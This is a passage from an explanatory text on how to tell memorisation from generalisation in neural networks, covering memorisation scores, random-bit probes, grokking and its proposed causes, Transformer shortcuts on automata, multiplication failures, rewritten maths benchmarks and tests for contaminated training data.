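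On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, 18,099 examples scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored at least 0.3. The examples with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Memorising high-scoring examples was still useful, since removing the 32% from ImageNet's training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of random examples.

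The same networks show how much each training example affects the answer on each test example. When this influence was above 0.4, the training and test pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. The method can therefore also find instance leakage, though it requires thousands of training runs.

A low score doesn't prove that the network has learned a rule. In the encrypted novel, the block "th" occurs thousands of times. Leaving out one copy changes almost nothing, so that copy's score is close to zero even if the network has only stored a table. The experimenter would have to leave out every copy of the block to detect the table, and every example encrypted under a key to detect that the key was stored.

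Feldman and Zhang also tried training a network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 examples scored above 0.25, instead of 18,099. The earlier layers had already been trained on every example, so leaving some out when retraining the last layer removed very little of those examples' influence.

### Four random bits as a reference

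So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, use a much cheaper probe that follows memorisation during a single training run. (Shin So is not the So whose networks predicted text keys.) Their main task is a standard method for comparing two DNA sequences, the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm. The network receives two strings of five letters, each A, C, G or T, and has to write out a 6 × 6 table of scores. The table starts with 0 in the top left corner, and each step along the top or left border subtracts 5. Every other entry is the largest of three numbers:

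- the entry diagonally above and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they don't
- the entry above, minus 5
- the entry to the left, minus 5

If both strings begin with A, the first inner entry is the largest of 0 + 5, −5 − 5 and −5 − 5, which is 5. A prediction counts as correct only if the whole table is right.

For the probe, the researchers drew four random bits for each training example, appended them to its target and kept them fixed throughout training. The table follows a rule that all the examples share, but nothing in the two strings helps predict the bits. The network can only memorise these bits, so its accuracy on them measures how far memorisation has progressed.

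With few training examples, the network's accuracy on the tables and on the random bits rose at about the same time. Its accuracy on new tables stayed low, as we would expect if it was memorising both. With more examples, it fitted the long tables before the four random bits. The tables contain far more to write out, so the network must have been using some of the rule.

The random bits took longer to memorise as the dataset grew. A lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause, because the suffixes of 100,000 examples contain only 400,000 bits, and a six-layer network of the kind used in the study has about ten million parameters. But training was limited to 50,000 updates with 160 examples each, so the network can see each example 40,000 times when there are 200 of them, but only 80 times when there are 100,000.

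Let A_T be the accuracy on training tables, A_R the accuracy on the random bits and A_V the accuracy on new tables. The researchers track the gap

G = A_T − A_R.

While accuracy on new tables was first rising from zero, G was close to A_V. For example, if the network got 40% of the training tables and 10% of the suffixes right, it would get about 30% of new tables right. The network therefore started to generalise before it had finished memorising.

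So and colleagues call the gap a diagnostic "rather than an exact partition of training examples", which means that the network did not necessarily memorise 10% of the tables and work out the other 30%. The random bits are a separate target, and memorising four bits need not be as hard as memorising a table. The gap also becomes an unreliable sign of memorisation later in training. Once the network gets every training table right, A_T can't rise any further, but A_R continues to rise. If A_R reaches 100%, the gap is zero, even if the network also solves every new table. A small gap therefore suggests memorisation only early in training, or when accuracy on new instances is low too.

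### When more data takes longer

The same study measured how many updates networks needed to reach a given accuracy with different amounts of training data. For multiplying two three-digit numbers, adding examples at first reduced the updates needed to do well on new problems, but made little difference once the training set passed a certain size.

For the alignment tables, networks needed the fewest updates at an intermediate dataset size. With larger datasets, they needed more updates on both training and new tables. This pattern held for networks with three to six layers and for one with eight, and also when the network had to produce only nine of the table's entries.

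More data can also make the training set faster to fit. Around the training set size at which networks began to solve some new tables, adding examples reduced the number of updates needed to get 98% of the training tables right. If the network memorised every table separately, more tables should take longer to fit. A partly learned rule explains the speed-up, because it covers many tables at once and leaves less to memorise.

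The slowdown is measured in updates. Each update uses a fixed number of examples, so a pass through a larger dataset takes more updates, but larger datasets needed fewer passes. The averages include only runs that reached the required accuracy within 50,000 updates.

To find out why the slowdown depends on the task, So and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a rule that updates every cell at each step based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. The network saw a row of 20 cells and had to produce the next eight rows. The input and output format is the same for all rules, so differences in learning must come from the rules themselves.

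The researchers calculated how well someone could predict a new cell from only some of the three old ones. Let Y be the new cell and U a choice of at most k old cells. Then

G_k = 1 − min H(Y | U),

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits, and the minimum is over all such choices. Rule 90 sets each cell to the parity of its two neighbours. Knowing one neighbour doesn't help, so G₁ = 0, but knowing both determines the answer, so G₂ = 1.

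| Rule | New cell | G₀ | G₁ | G₂ | G₃ | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 in five of the eight cases | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.750 | 1 | faster at first, then little change |
| 90 | parity of the two neighbours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | slower at large sizes |
| 150 | parity of all three cells | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | rarely generalised within the budget |

Rule 110 was the easiest, although two cells predict its result less accurately than they predict Rule 90's. Being able to beat chance with one cell or none seems to matter more, because it gives a network somewhere to start.

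A smaller dataset can help with Rule 90, possibly because some cells in a small random sample correlate with the result by chance. These correlations may help the network begin to learn, and they weaken as the sample grows. The researchers created such correlations deliberately by training networks only on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones. At large dataset sizes, these networks needed far fewer updates to solve ordinary random rows.

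Another test compared networks trained on two kinds of dataset with 2,000 rows and identical targets. In one kind, no single cell predicted anything about the first new row. Over nine runs on each kind, networks took longer on average to fit this one. But both experiments also changed other properties of the input rows, and the second measured only how fast the networks fitted their training data.

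Accidental patterns in single cells are probably not the whole explanation. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) also found that repeating a smaller dataset can speed up learning on several algorithmic tasks. They attribute the speed-up to sampling biases that help the network's layers grow at suitable rates. According to So and colleagues, the speed-up on parity remained even when the data had neither input biases nor links between single inputs and the answer. Nobody has yet measured such patterns in the alignment task, where the slowdown first appeared.

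### Patterns before noise

The random-suffix probe relies on a difference between learning patterns and memorising noise that researchers had already seen in networks trained on images. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels in two image datasets with random ones. The networks learned patterns from the correct labels first, so their accuracy on new images peaked before they had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the random labels.

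Another experiment trained 100 networks for a single pass through the data and recorded which examples each one got wrong. With real data, some examples were classified correctly by nearly all the networks and others by almost none. With random inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. If a network stored each example separately, all the examples should be about equally hard to learn, so the result suggests that networks trained on real data use patterns instead.

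The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives a plausible reason for this order. Examples that share a pattern change the parameters in similar directions, so their gradients add up. The gradients from randomly labelled examples point in different directions and largely cancel out, so they have little effect early in training.

The first pattern a network learns may not be the intended function. For the encrypted novel, it could be the fixed bits in the codes for letters. An early rise in test accuracy therefore shows that the network has found some regularity, but the tests for baselines and leaks are needed to identify it.

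It is less clear what networks do with new inputs when there was no pattern to learn. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same 50,000 randomly labelled photographs, changing only the starting parameters. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training photographs. On new ones, they became more confident during training but disagreed more with each other. Their predicted labels for a given new photograph were spread evenly over the ten classes. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed much less.

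Comparing several networks trained from different starting parameters provides a check that needs no labels for the new inputs. If the networks fit the training data but confidently disagree on new inputs, the data did not lead them to a common rule. Agreement is weaker evidence that they learned the intended rule, because networks can share a shortcut. For example, networks that all learned the rule for the same key would agree on any ciphertext, but they would all be wrong if it was produced with another key.

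Attri and Guth also found that the networks needed fewer passes through a larger dataset to memorise random labels. They describe the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy as a + b/n, where n is the number of examples. For random labels, a is about 34.7 and b about 75,000, which gives about 59 passes for 3,125 photographs and 36 for all 50,000. The total number of updates still rises about tenfold, because each pass through the larger set takes sixteen times as many updates.

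Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite, that memorising noise takes more passes as the dataset grows. The two studies used different networks and accuracy thresholds, and Attri and Guth ran each setting only once. The results may differ because the data filled different shares of the networks' capacity, since Song and Ye found that memorising becomes much slower as a network fills up. In any case, a short training time on a large dataset isn't evidence that the network found a rule.

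### Grokking

With noisy labels, the best network appears early and further training makes it worse, but on some tasks with exact rules the best network appears late. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers on some of the entries in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97, then tested them on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn how the numbers relate from the equations alone.

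In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the network trained on half of the 9,312 equations (97 × 96) for division modulo 97, or 4,656 of them. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 updates. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 updates, and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

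The network could easily memorise the 4,656 answers, which contain about 31,000 bits, because it had about 400,000 parameters. Someone who stopped training after 50,000 updates would have had good reason to conclude, correctly, that the network at that point had only memorised them.

The loss on the withheld equations was even more misleading than the accuracy. It rose from about 100 updates until about 100,000, and only then fell. A rising loss on withheld data normally indicates that overfitting is getting worse and that training should stop.

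Such long delays occurred when the training set was close to the smallest size from which the network could generalise at all. With more data, training and test accuracy rose together. In another task, which combines permutations of five objects, the network trained on around 25–30% of the data, and within that range each percentage point removed increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make generalisation take between five and eight times as long.

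For some operations, the network never generalised during training. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed on new equations even with 95% of the table in the training set. Training on this task was limited to 100,000 updates, about when the division network had only begun to improve. The researchers left weight decay out of the division run to emphasise the delay, but used it in most of their other runs. The two cases are therefore not directly comparable, but the network might still have learned the polynomial with a longer run.

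Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the delay in 384 settings on modular arithmetic and fitted the formula

T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64),

where T is the time until the network generalises, H its width, D the number of examples, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the data makes generalisation about four times faster, while doubling the width makes it only about 1.2 times faster. The formula accounts for about 73% of the variation, so it gives a rough guide to the settings but not a reliable date for a particular run. It also has a limit, because above a weight decay of about 1 the networks no longer grokked.

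### Why a rule can replace a table

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why a network may still change after it answers every training example correctly. They suppose that the network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising one, both of which fit the training data. By a circuit, they mean a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into answers.

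The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the answer with the highest logit wins. Increasing the lead of the right answer makes the network more confident and reduces the loss further. This normally requires larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. The total loss is

L = L_fit + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where L_fit measures how well the network fits the labels, ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters, known as their norm, and α sets the strength of weight decay. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller parameters. Training can then reduce the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

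On this account, grokking needs three conditions. The generalising circuit must work on new inputs while the memorising circuit does not, it must be more efficient than the memorising circuit, and it must develop more slowly, or the network would generalise from the start. Varma and colleagues built a small simulation with two ready-made tables in place of the circuits, and found delayed generalisation only when all three conditions held.

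Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. Suppose that, at a certain level of confidence, the rule adds 100 to the penalty and memorising adds 0.05 per example. Memorising then adds less than the rule below 2,000 examples and more above that. The actual penalty for memorising needn't rise in a straight line. The argument only requires that it rises with the number of examples while the penalty for the rule stays the same. Varma and colleagues call the number of examples at which the two penalties are equal the critical dataset size.

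"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tested whether memorising needs larger parameters as the dataset grows, using networks trained on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels measured memorising alone. Networks trained on large datasets measured the rule alone, after a check that nearly all of their logits came from the known circuit for modular addition. To produce the same logits, memorising required larger parameters as the dataset grew, while the rule did not. The parameter size required also varied widely between runs with different starting parameters, so there is no single exact dataset size above which the rule needs smaller parameters than memorising.

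The theory also predicts what happens if a network learns the rule and then continues training on a subset below the critical size. Memorising becomes the more efficient solution again, so the network should return to it, even though it already answers every example in the subset correctly. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. When they tested it, test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero for small enough subsets, with a sharp change around a certain size. That size was nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because the strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient.

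This is strong support, because forgetting is ordinarily explained by new training material replacing the old, and here there was no new material. In practice, it also means that further training on a small part of the data can make a network lose the rule even after it has passed every test for generalisation, and its training accuracy would not show the loss.

The researchers also looked for networks that end up between the two solutions, using 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples, somewhat above their estimate of the critical size. At least six runs settled at middling test accuracy, one of them at 83%. This is weaker evidence, because it would also have been consistent with the theory if every network had ended up entirely with one circuit or the other. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before they solved every example.

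### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency account depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' best-known run used none. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent may also favour efficient circuits, but more weakly, which would fit the longer delays without weight decay.

In an earlier paper, *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also give the size of the parameters a central role. They argue that a network can fit its training data at almost any large parameter norm (the overall size of its parameters), but does well on test data only when the norm is within a certain range. A network whose parameters start too large therefore fits its training data quickly but takes a long time to reach that range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic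 tasks.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a different obstacle. A classifier usually turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_y = e^(z_y) / Σₖ e^(z_k).

Once the network gets every training answer right, multiplying all the logits by the same number larger than 1 lowers the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues show that the gradient then points largely in the direction that scales up the logits this way. Most of each update therefore makes the network more confident without helping it find the rule.

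Eventually, rounding stops progress towards the rule. In the usual 32-bit format, adding a number much smaller than one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. Since e⁻¹⁶ is about one ten-millionth, the computed probability becomes exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0 when the right answer's score leads every other score by somewhat more than 16. The part of the gradient that strengthens the right answer then disappears.

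The researchers tested this by training networks in 64-bit precision, and those that had begun to generalise continued to do so for longer before stopping. Replacing softmax with a function that grows more slowly let networks grok without weight decay in settings where they had previously done no better than guessing. Removing the part of the gradient that only scales the logits made networks generalise without the long delay.

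These experiments changed the suspected cause directly, so they are good evidence that it can both delay and prevent generalisation. The parameters grew while the networks with the new function were grokking, so grokking doesn't require a shrinking norm. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking without weight decay while the norm rose steadily. But neither result shows that the efficiency account is wrong when weight decay is present, which is the case Varma and colleagues tested.

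Researchers still disagree about the role of the weight norm in grokking. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives a proof that a delay requires the memorising solution to have a larger norm than the later one. The proof covers training with weight decay, so grokking without weight decay does not contradict it. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) also argues that the norm causes the delay. On parities of a few bits, however, the first paper found no delay in any of 15 runs, while the second reports grokking.

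*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) instead attributes grokking to the size of the updates relative to the parameters. Weight decay shrinks the parameters, which makes each update relatively larger. In the experiments, networks generalised quickly and consistently when the researchers regularly reset the parameters to their original norm, so networks can generalise without the norm falling.

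*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) uses a model simple enough to solve exactly, and its analysis suggests that several causes can produce the same curve. Each input contains one weak signal of size ε that always gives the right label, and d random numbers unrelated to the label. The model learns a weight for each random number, while the signal's weight is the product of two further parameters. The model can fit many training labels quickly using the random numbers, but learning the signal takes time of order 1/ε.

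If there are more random numbers than examples, the model without weight decay fits everything by memorising and stays at 50% on new inputs. If there are fewer, it eventually learns the signal and generalises, even without weight decay. Too much weight decay prevents this. At the end of training, the signal's contribution is

θ = 1 − λ/(εq), or 0 if that is negative,

where λ is the strength of weight decay and q is the share of the labels' variation that the random numbers cannot fit. With 400 examples and 360 random numbers, q is about 0.1. For ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.0001 gives θ ≈ 0.9, enough for the model to reach 95% test accuracy. A weight decay of 0.001 gives θ ≈ 0, so the model never generalises. Before the signal has grown, both models have high training accuracy and are still far from solving new inputs.

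### What a flat test curve leaves open

A network that has only memorised its training data at one checkpoint may generalise later, but a flat test curve doesn't show whether it will. The network may be making slow progress, in which case longer training can help. Longer training won't help if the training set is below the critical size, weight decay is too strong, or rounding errors have stopped learning altogether.

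Some of these cases are easy to check. If the loss on many training examples is exactly zero, the experimenter can repeat the run with higher precision or a different loss. They can also vary weight decay and add training data, which usually shortens the delay on modular arithmetic. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a warning sign inside the network, a drop in how evenly its activity spreads over different directions, and reports that this drop comes before generalisation. If that holds on other tasks, an experimenter could learn more from it than from the test curve.

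A report of a negative result should include the training budget and the amount of data. An experiment can show that the network did not generalise within 100,000 updates on 30% of the table, but not that it cannot learn the operation. A report of a positive result should also include the checkpoint, because later training can undo the result.

Grokking is still no reason to expect a memorising network to break a full-strength cipher, however long it trains. In the arithmetic experiments, networks learned from a substantial share of all possible inputs. Even the smallest datasets in Varma's search for middling accuracy contained about 12% of them, whereas any practical training set for a cipher with 128-bit blocks covers a negligible share of the possible inputs.

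## Testing on longer, harder and rewritten problems

Even an instance-level split doesn't show whether a learned rule works beyond the range of the training data if the test instances are as short, easy and conventionally worded as the training instances. To test this, the experimenter has to change something that stayed the same throughout training.

| Test | Example | What failure suggests | What else could cause it |
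|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | Six-digit multiplication after training on up to four digits | The learned rule doesn't extend to longer inputs | Some input positions never occurred in training |
| Greater depth | A word problem with six dependent steps after training on three | The network relies on familiar sequences of steps | Small errors at each step add up |
| Changed surface | The same word problem with new names and numbers | The network relies on wording or numbers it has seen | The new numbers are harder to calculate with, or the scores differ by chance |

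None of these failures proves that the network stored individual answers, because it may have learned a rule that works for practically every input of the training length and fails on longer ones.

### Counting instead of stepping

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads one symbol at a time, and its old state and the new symbol together determine its next state:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t),

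where q_t is the state after t symbols, σ_t is the t-th symbol and δ is the table of moves. The parity automaton has two states, even and odd. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone, so on the input 1 0 1 1 the automaton starts at even and goes through odd, odd, even and odd.

This problem is easier than the secret parities discussed earlier because every position affects the answer and training provides the correct state after each bit.

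A recurrent network reads symbols in order and carries a memory forward, so it can copy the automaton step by step. A Transformer processes all positions together in a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than there are symbols. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove that a Transformer can still simulate any finite automaton on T symbols with a number of layers proportional to log T. They call these solutions shortcuts because the network skips the step-by-step computation, but such a shortcut can be correct on every input.

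For parity, a single layer is enough:

1. At each position, the attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions, counts the ones so far.
2. The rest of the layer turns the count into "even" or "odd".

For 1 0 1 1, the counts are 1, 1, 2 and 3, which gives odd, odd, even and odd, as before. The weak point is the conversion from counts to states. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, this conversion is in effect a stored list of each count's parity, and training can only fill in entries for counts that occur in the data.

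Small Transformers were trained on random sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. Training was unstable, but for every automaton, the best of 20 runs produced a network that scored above 99% on new sequences. That network can't have memorised the answers, because training used at most a million sequences and there are about 10³⁰ possible ones even with only two symbols.

Each bit in the parity sequences was equally likely to be zero or one. In 100 such bits, the number of ones lies between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time, and a million sequences would almost certainly not include any with 80 ones. When the researchers changed the proportion of ones in the test, the Transformers' accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from a half, while a recurrent network's stayed at 100%. The Transformers failed on counts that training had not covered, as we would expect if they were counting the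 ones.

The Transformers also did much worse on sequences longer than those in training. Unfamiliar positions were only part of the reason, since shifting the positions at random during training helped but did not restore perfect accuracy. A Transformer trained to write down each state and attend mainly to recent positions stayed perfectly accurate on longer sequences and unusual counts. Each step then needed only the last state and the next bit.

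The failing networks had therefore generalised across sequences but had probably memorised the parity of each count. A larger test set of the same kind would hardly ever have exposed this. Some networks do pass a length test. The next section examines one of them, a sorting network that generalises from lists of 16 numbers to lists of 128.

### Multiplication from familiar pieces

Language models fail in a similar way on multiplication. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a calculation as a graph in which each intermediate result is a node. To calculate 7 × 49, for example, we multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write 3 and carry 6, multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, and add the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. The graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of steps, and its width roughly measures how many values the calculation has to keep at once.

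Researchers further trained GPT-3, an early large language model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was nearly perfect on withheld problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on problems that required wider or deeper computations. Training it on written-out steps as well as answers didn't help it with larger problems.

The high score on familiar sizes may partly reflect leakage of test problems into the training data. About 80% of the problems were used for training. If the random split treated 123 × 456 and 456 × 123 as separate problems, roughly four in five test problems also appeared in the training data with their factors swapped.

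Dziri and colleagues then searched the training set for pieces of each test calculation, where a piece is an intermediate result and everything that leads to it. Pieces of the problems that the model got right appeared significantly more often in training than pieces of those it got wrong. This suggests that the model combined familiar pieces, but it is only a correlation. Problems with many zeros or repeated digits are probably both easier to calculate and made of pieces that are more common in training.

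A model can also get some digits right without doing the whole multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so any number ending in 7 times any number ending in 9 ends in 3. The first digit of the product depends mostly on the first digits of the factors. The models had learned both patterns, so a score that counts correct digits needs its own baseline, as the per-bit scores on ciphers do.

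On four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size missing from this model's training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after at least one mistake in the written steps. The model can't have reached those answers by following its steps. Dziri and colleagues suggest it had memorised common products during its original training, though it may also have calculated some answers without using the steps.

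Failure on deeper problems does not require a missing rule. Suppose a step goes wrong with probability ε, and a later step restores the right value by luck with probability at most c. If s_n is the probability of being right after n steps, then

s_n ≤ (1 − ε)s_{n−1} + c(1 − s_{n−1}) = (1 − ε − c)s_{n−1} + c.

As n grows, this bound approaches c/(c + ε). With ε = 1% and c = 0.1%, the model would eventually be right at most 9% of the time. The same would be true of a person who knew the method perfectly but never checked for slips. The argument explains why accuracy falls with depth, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on depth, because a model that makes fewer errors per step can go further.

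Dziri and colleagues also tested whether the model would grok multiplication. They continued training for about 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, and saw no improvement on larger problems. Some of the small networks described in the previous section needed far more passes than that, so this doesn't rule out grokking.

### What newer training methods changed

Later work shows that the training method was a large part of the problem. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on questions and answers, a two-layer network and a twelve-layer network both got less than 1% right. They also cite a much larger model, with two billion parameters, that reached 95%.

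The difficulty lies in the middle digits. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0, the k-th digit of the product comes from

ĉ_k = Σ_{i+j=k} aᵢbⱼ + r_{k−1}, c_k = ĉ_k mod 10, r_k = ⌊ĉ_k/10⌋,

where r_k is the carry and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 12 × 34, ĉ₀ = 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8 with no carry. Then ĉ₁ = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1, and ĉ₂ = 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. The answer is 408.

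When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth digit from the right of the answer depends on four products of digits and a carry that depends on six other products. The ordinary network soon learned the last two digits and the first, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in the middle. The patterns found by Dziri and colleagues help least with these middle digits.

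A two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when its training examples initially included the working. For 12 × 34, the working is the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum, 408. The researchers removed a little more of the working in each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained. Bai and colleagues also got perfect accuracy without written working, by training a network to predict both the running sum and the answer. Both methods supply intermediate results, an approach that had already made parities learnable.

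The training and test numbers had the same length, so the 100% score shows that a small Transformer can learn four-digit multiplication, but doesn't show whether it can multiply five-digit numbers. A correct product from a commercial assistant is even weaker evidence that the model has learned to multiply, because some recent models may be using a calculator or another tool, as Bai and colleagues note.

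Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, reports a network with only 321 parameters that passes a demanding length test. It was trained on binary numbers of two to six bits and correctly multiplied every random pair tested, at lengths up to 4,096 bits. Wei tested 50 pairs at 4,096 bits, so an error rate of a few percent could have gone unnoticed.

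The network works on a grid that already contains every product of one bit from each number. It repeatedly updates each cell using only the cell itself and its neighbours, which moves the products into one column and passes on the carries. In binary, 3 × 3 is 11 × 11, and the four bit products are worth 1, 2, 2 and 4. The two 2s carry to make another 4, and the two 4s then make an 8. That leaves an 8 and a 1, which is 1001 in binary, or nine.

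Wei supplied the grid, told the network whether each cell's value was odd or even, and trained it on the correct next step from many intermediate states. The network therefore learned one step of a known method and did not discover how to multiply. Transformers and other networks given the same grid also learned this step perfectly on the training sizes, but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat it. So how far a learned rule extends depends on the architecture and the input format as well as the task.

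### Rewritten school problems

Researchers can't easily control what a commercial language model saw in training, so they often rewrite public test questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 test questions from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems, and turned them into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question, which made 50 new test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them.

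Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new sets. Changing only the names made little difference, while changing the numbers lowered scores more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into training data, and that the models were imitating solution steps they had seen instead of reasoning. However, GPT-4o and Llama3-8B scored only negligibly lower on the new sets.

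They also found it striking that scores varied so much between versions. The best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart for one model and around 15 for another. But if a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions, its score has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 18 points apart. This gap is smaller if some questions are much easier than others, but chance could still plausibly explain the reported gaps.

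Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all of them openly available. They estimated the probability p of a correct answer with the model

log(p/(1 − p)) = uₜ + bV + cγ.

In this formula, uₜ represents how easy template t is. V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a rewritten one, so b measures the effect of rewriting. γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, which is about 3.4 for a question containing 44 and 58.

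Before adjusting for the size of the numbers, Długosz and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of rewriting in only eight of the 20 models. At the 5% threshold they used, about one model in 20 would show such an effect by chance. The rewritten questions also contained larger numbers on average than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. After Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight.

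One model, phi-2, no longer showed a significant drop in performance when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. It had apparently been setting up the problems correctly but making mistakes with the larger numbers. For two other models, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drop except patterns learned from training data.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because the original score rests on only 100 questions. If each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 21 or more of the 25 would fall less than once in 2,000 tries. But all the models answered the same questions, so if the originals happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model would score lower on the new ones. The larger numbers in the new versions could have made them harder.

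Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65% on such questions, a drop that noise and arithmetic don't explain.

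School problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so using every number works on nearly all of them, and the models may have learned to do this as a shortcut. Showing two of the models eight worked versions of the same question, without the irrelevant detail, didn't restore their scores. Some models that scored lower on the ordinary questions did much better with this help.

The study also tested models on questions with more conditions. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 reduces that to $18. Accuracy fell with each added condition, and fell faster as the questions got longer.

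If the chance of error per step is constant, each extra step should lower the score slightly less than the one before, so an accelerating fall suggests something more than accumulated errors. But an added condition can require more than one new step, as Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

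### Finishing a question from its opening words

A more direct test for memorised questions is to show a model only the beginning of each question and see whether it can complete the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with several sets of maths problems, including MATH-500, a widely used set of 500. The table gives the percentage of questions that a model completed word for word.

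| Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 40% shown | Llama3.1-8B, first 60% shown | Llama3.1-8B, first 40% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 36.1 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen model answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly after seeing only the first 60% of each. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model, it answered 2% of the shortened questions correctly, which shows how often it succeeds by guessing. Nobody could work out the missing 40% of a question from the rest, so the model must have seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training.

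When the models were given 80% of each question, even Llama completed 17.8% of the questions in MATH-500, and the Qwen model completed 5% of those in LiveMathBench. Many questions probably end in a standard phrase that a model can predict. The test can also miss contamination, since a model trained on a translated or reworded question might not reproduce the original. A model that has memorised a question may also be able to solve it.

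The finding matters for research on reinforcement learning. In the method Wu and colleagues examined, a model writes several solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Earlier researchers had reported that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but found that random rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse.

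Random rewards contain no information about mathematics. Part of the gain from training on them came from how the researchers had measured the starting score. They had put the questions into a chat format that the base model had not trained on. Before any reinforcement learning, the model scored much higher without that format, so some of the later improvement only made up for the unfamiliar format.

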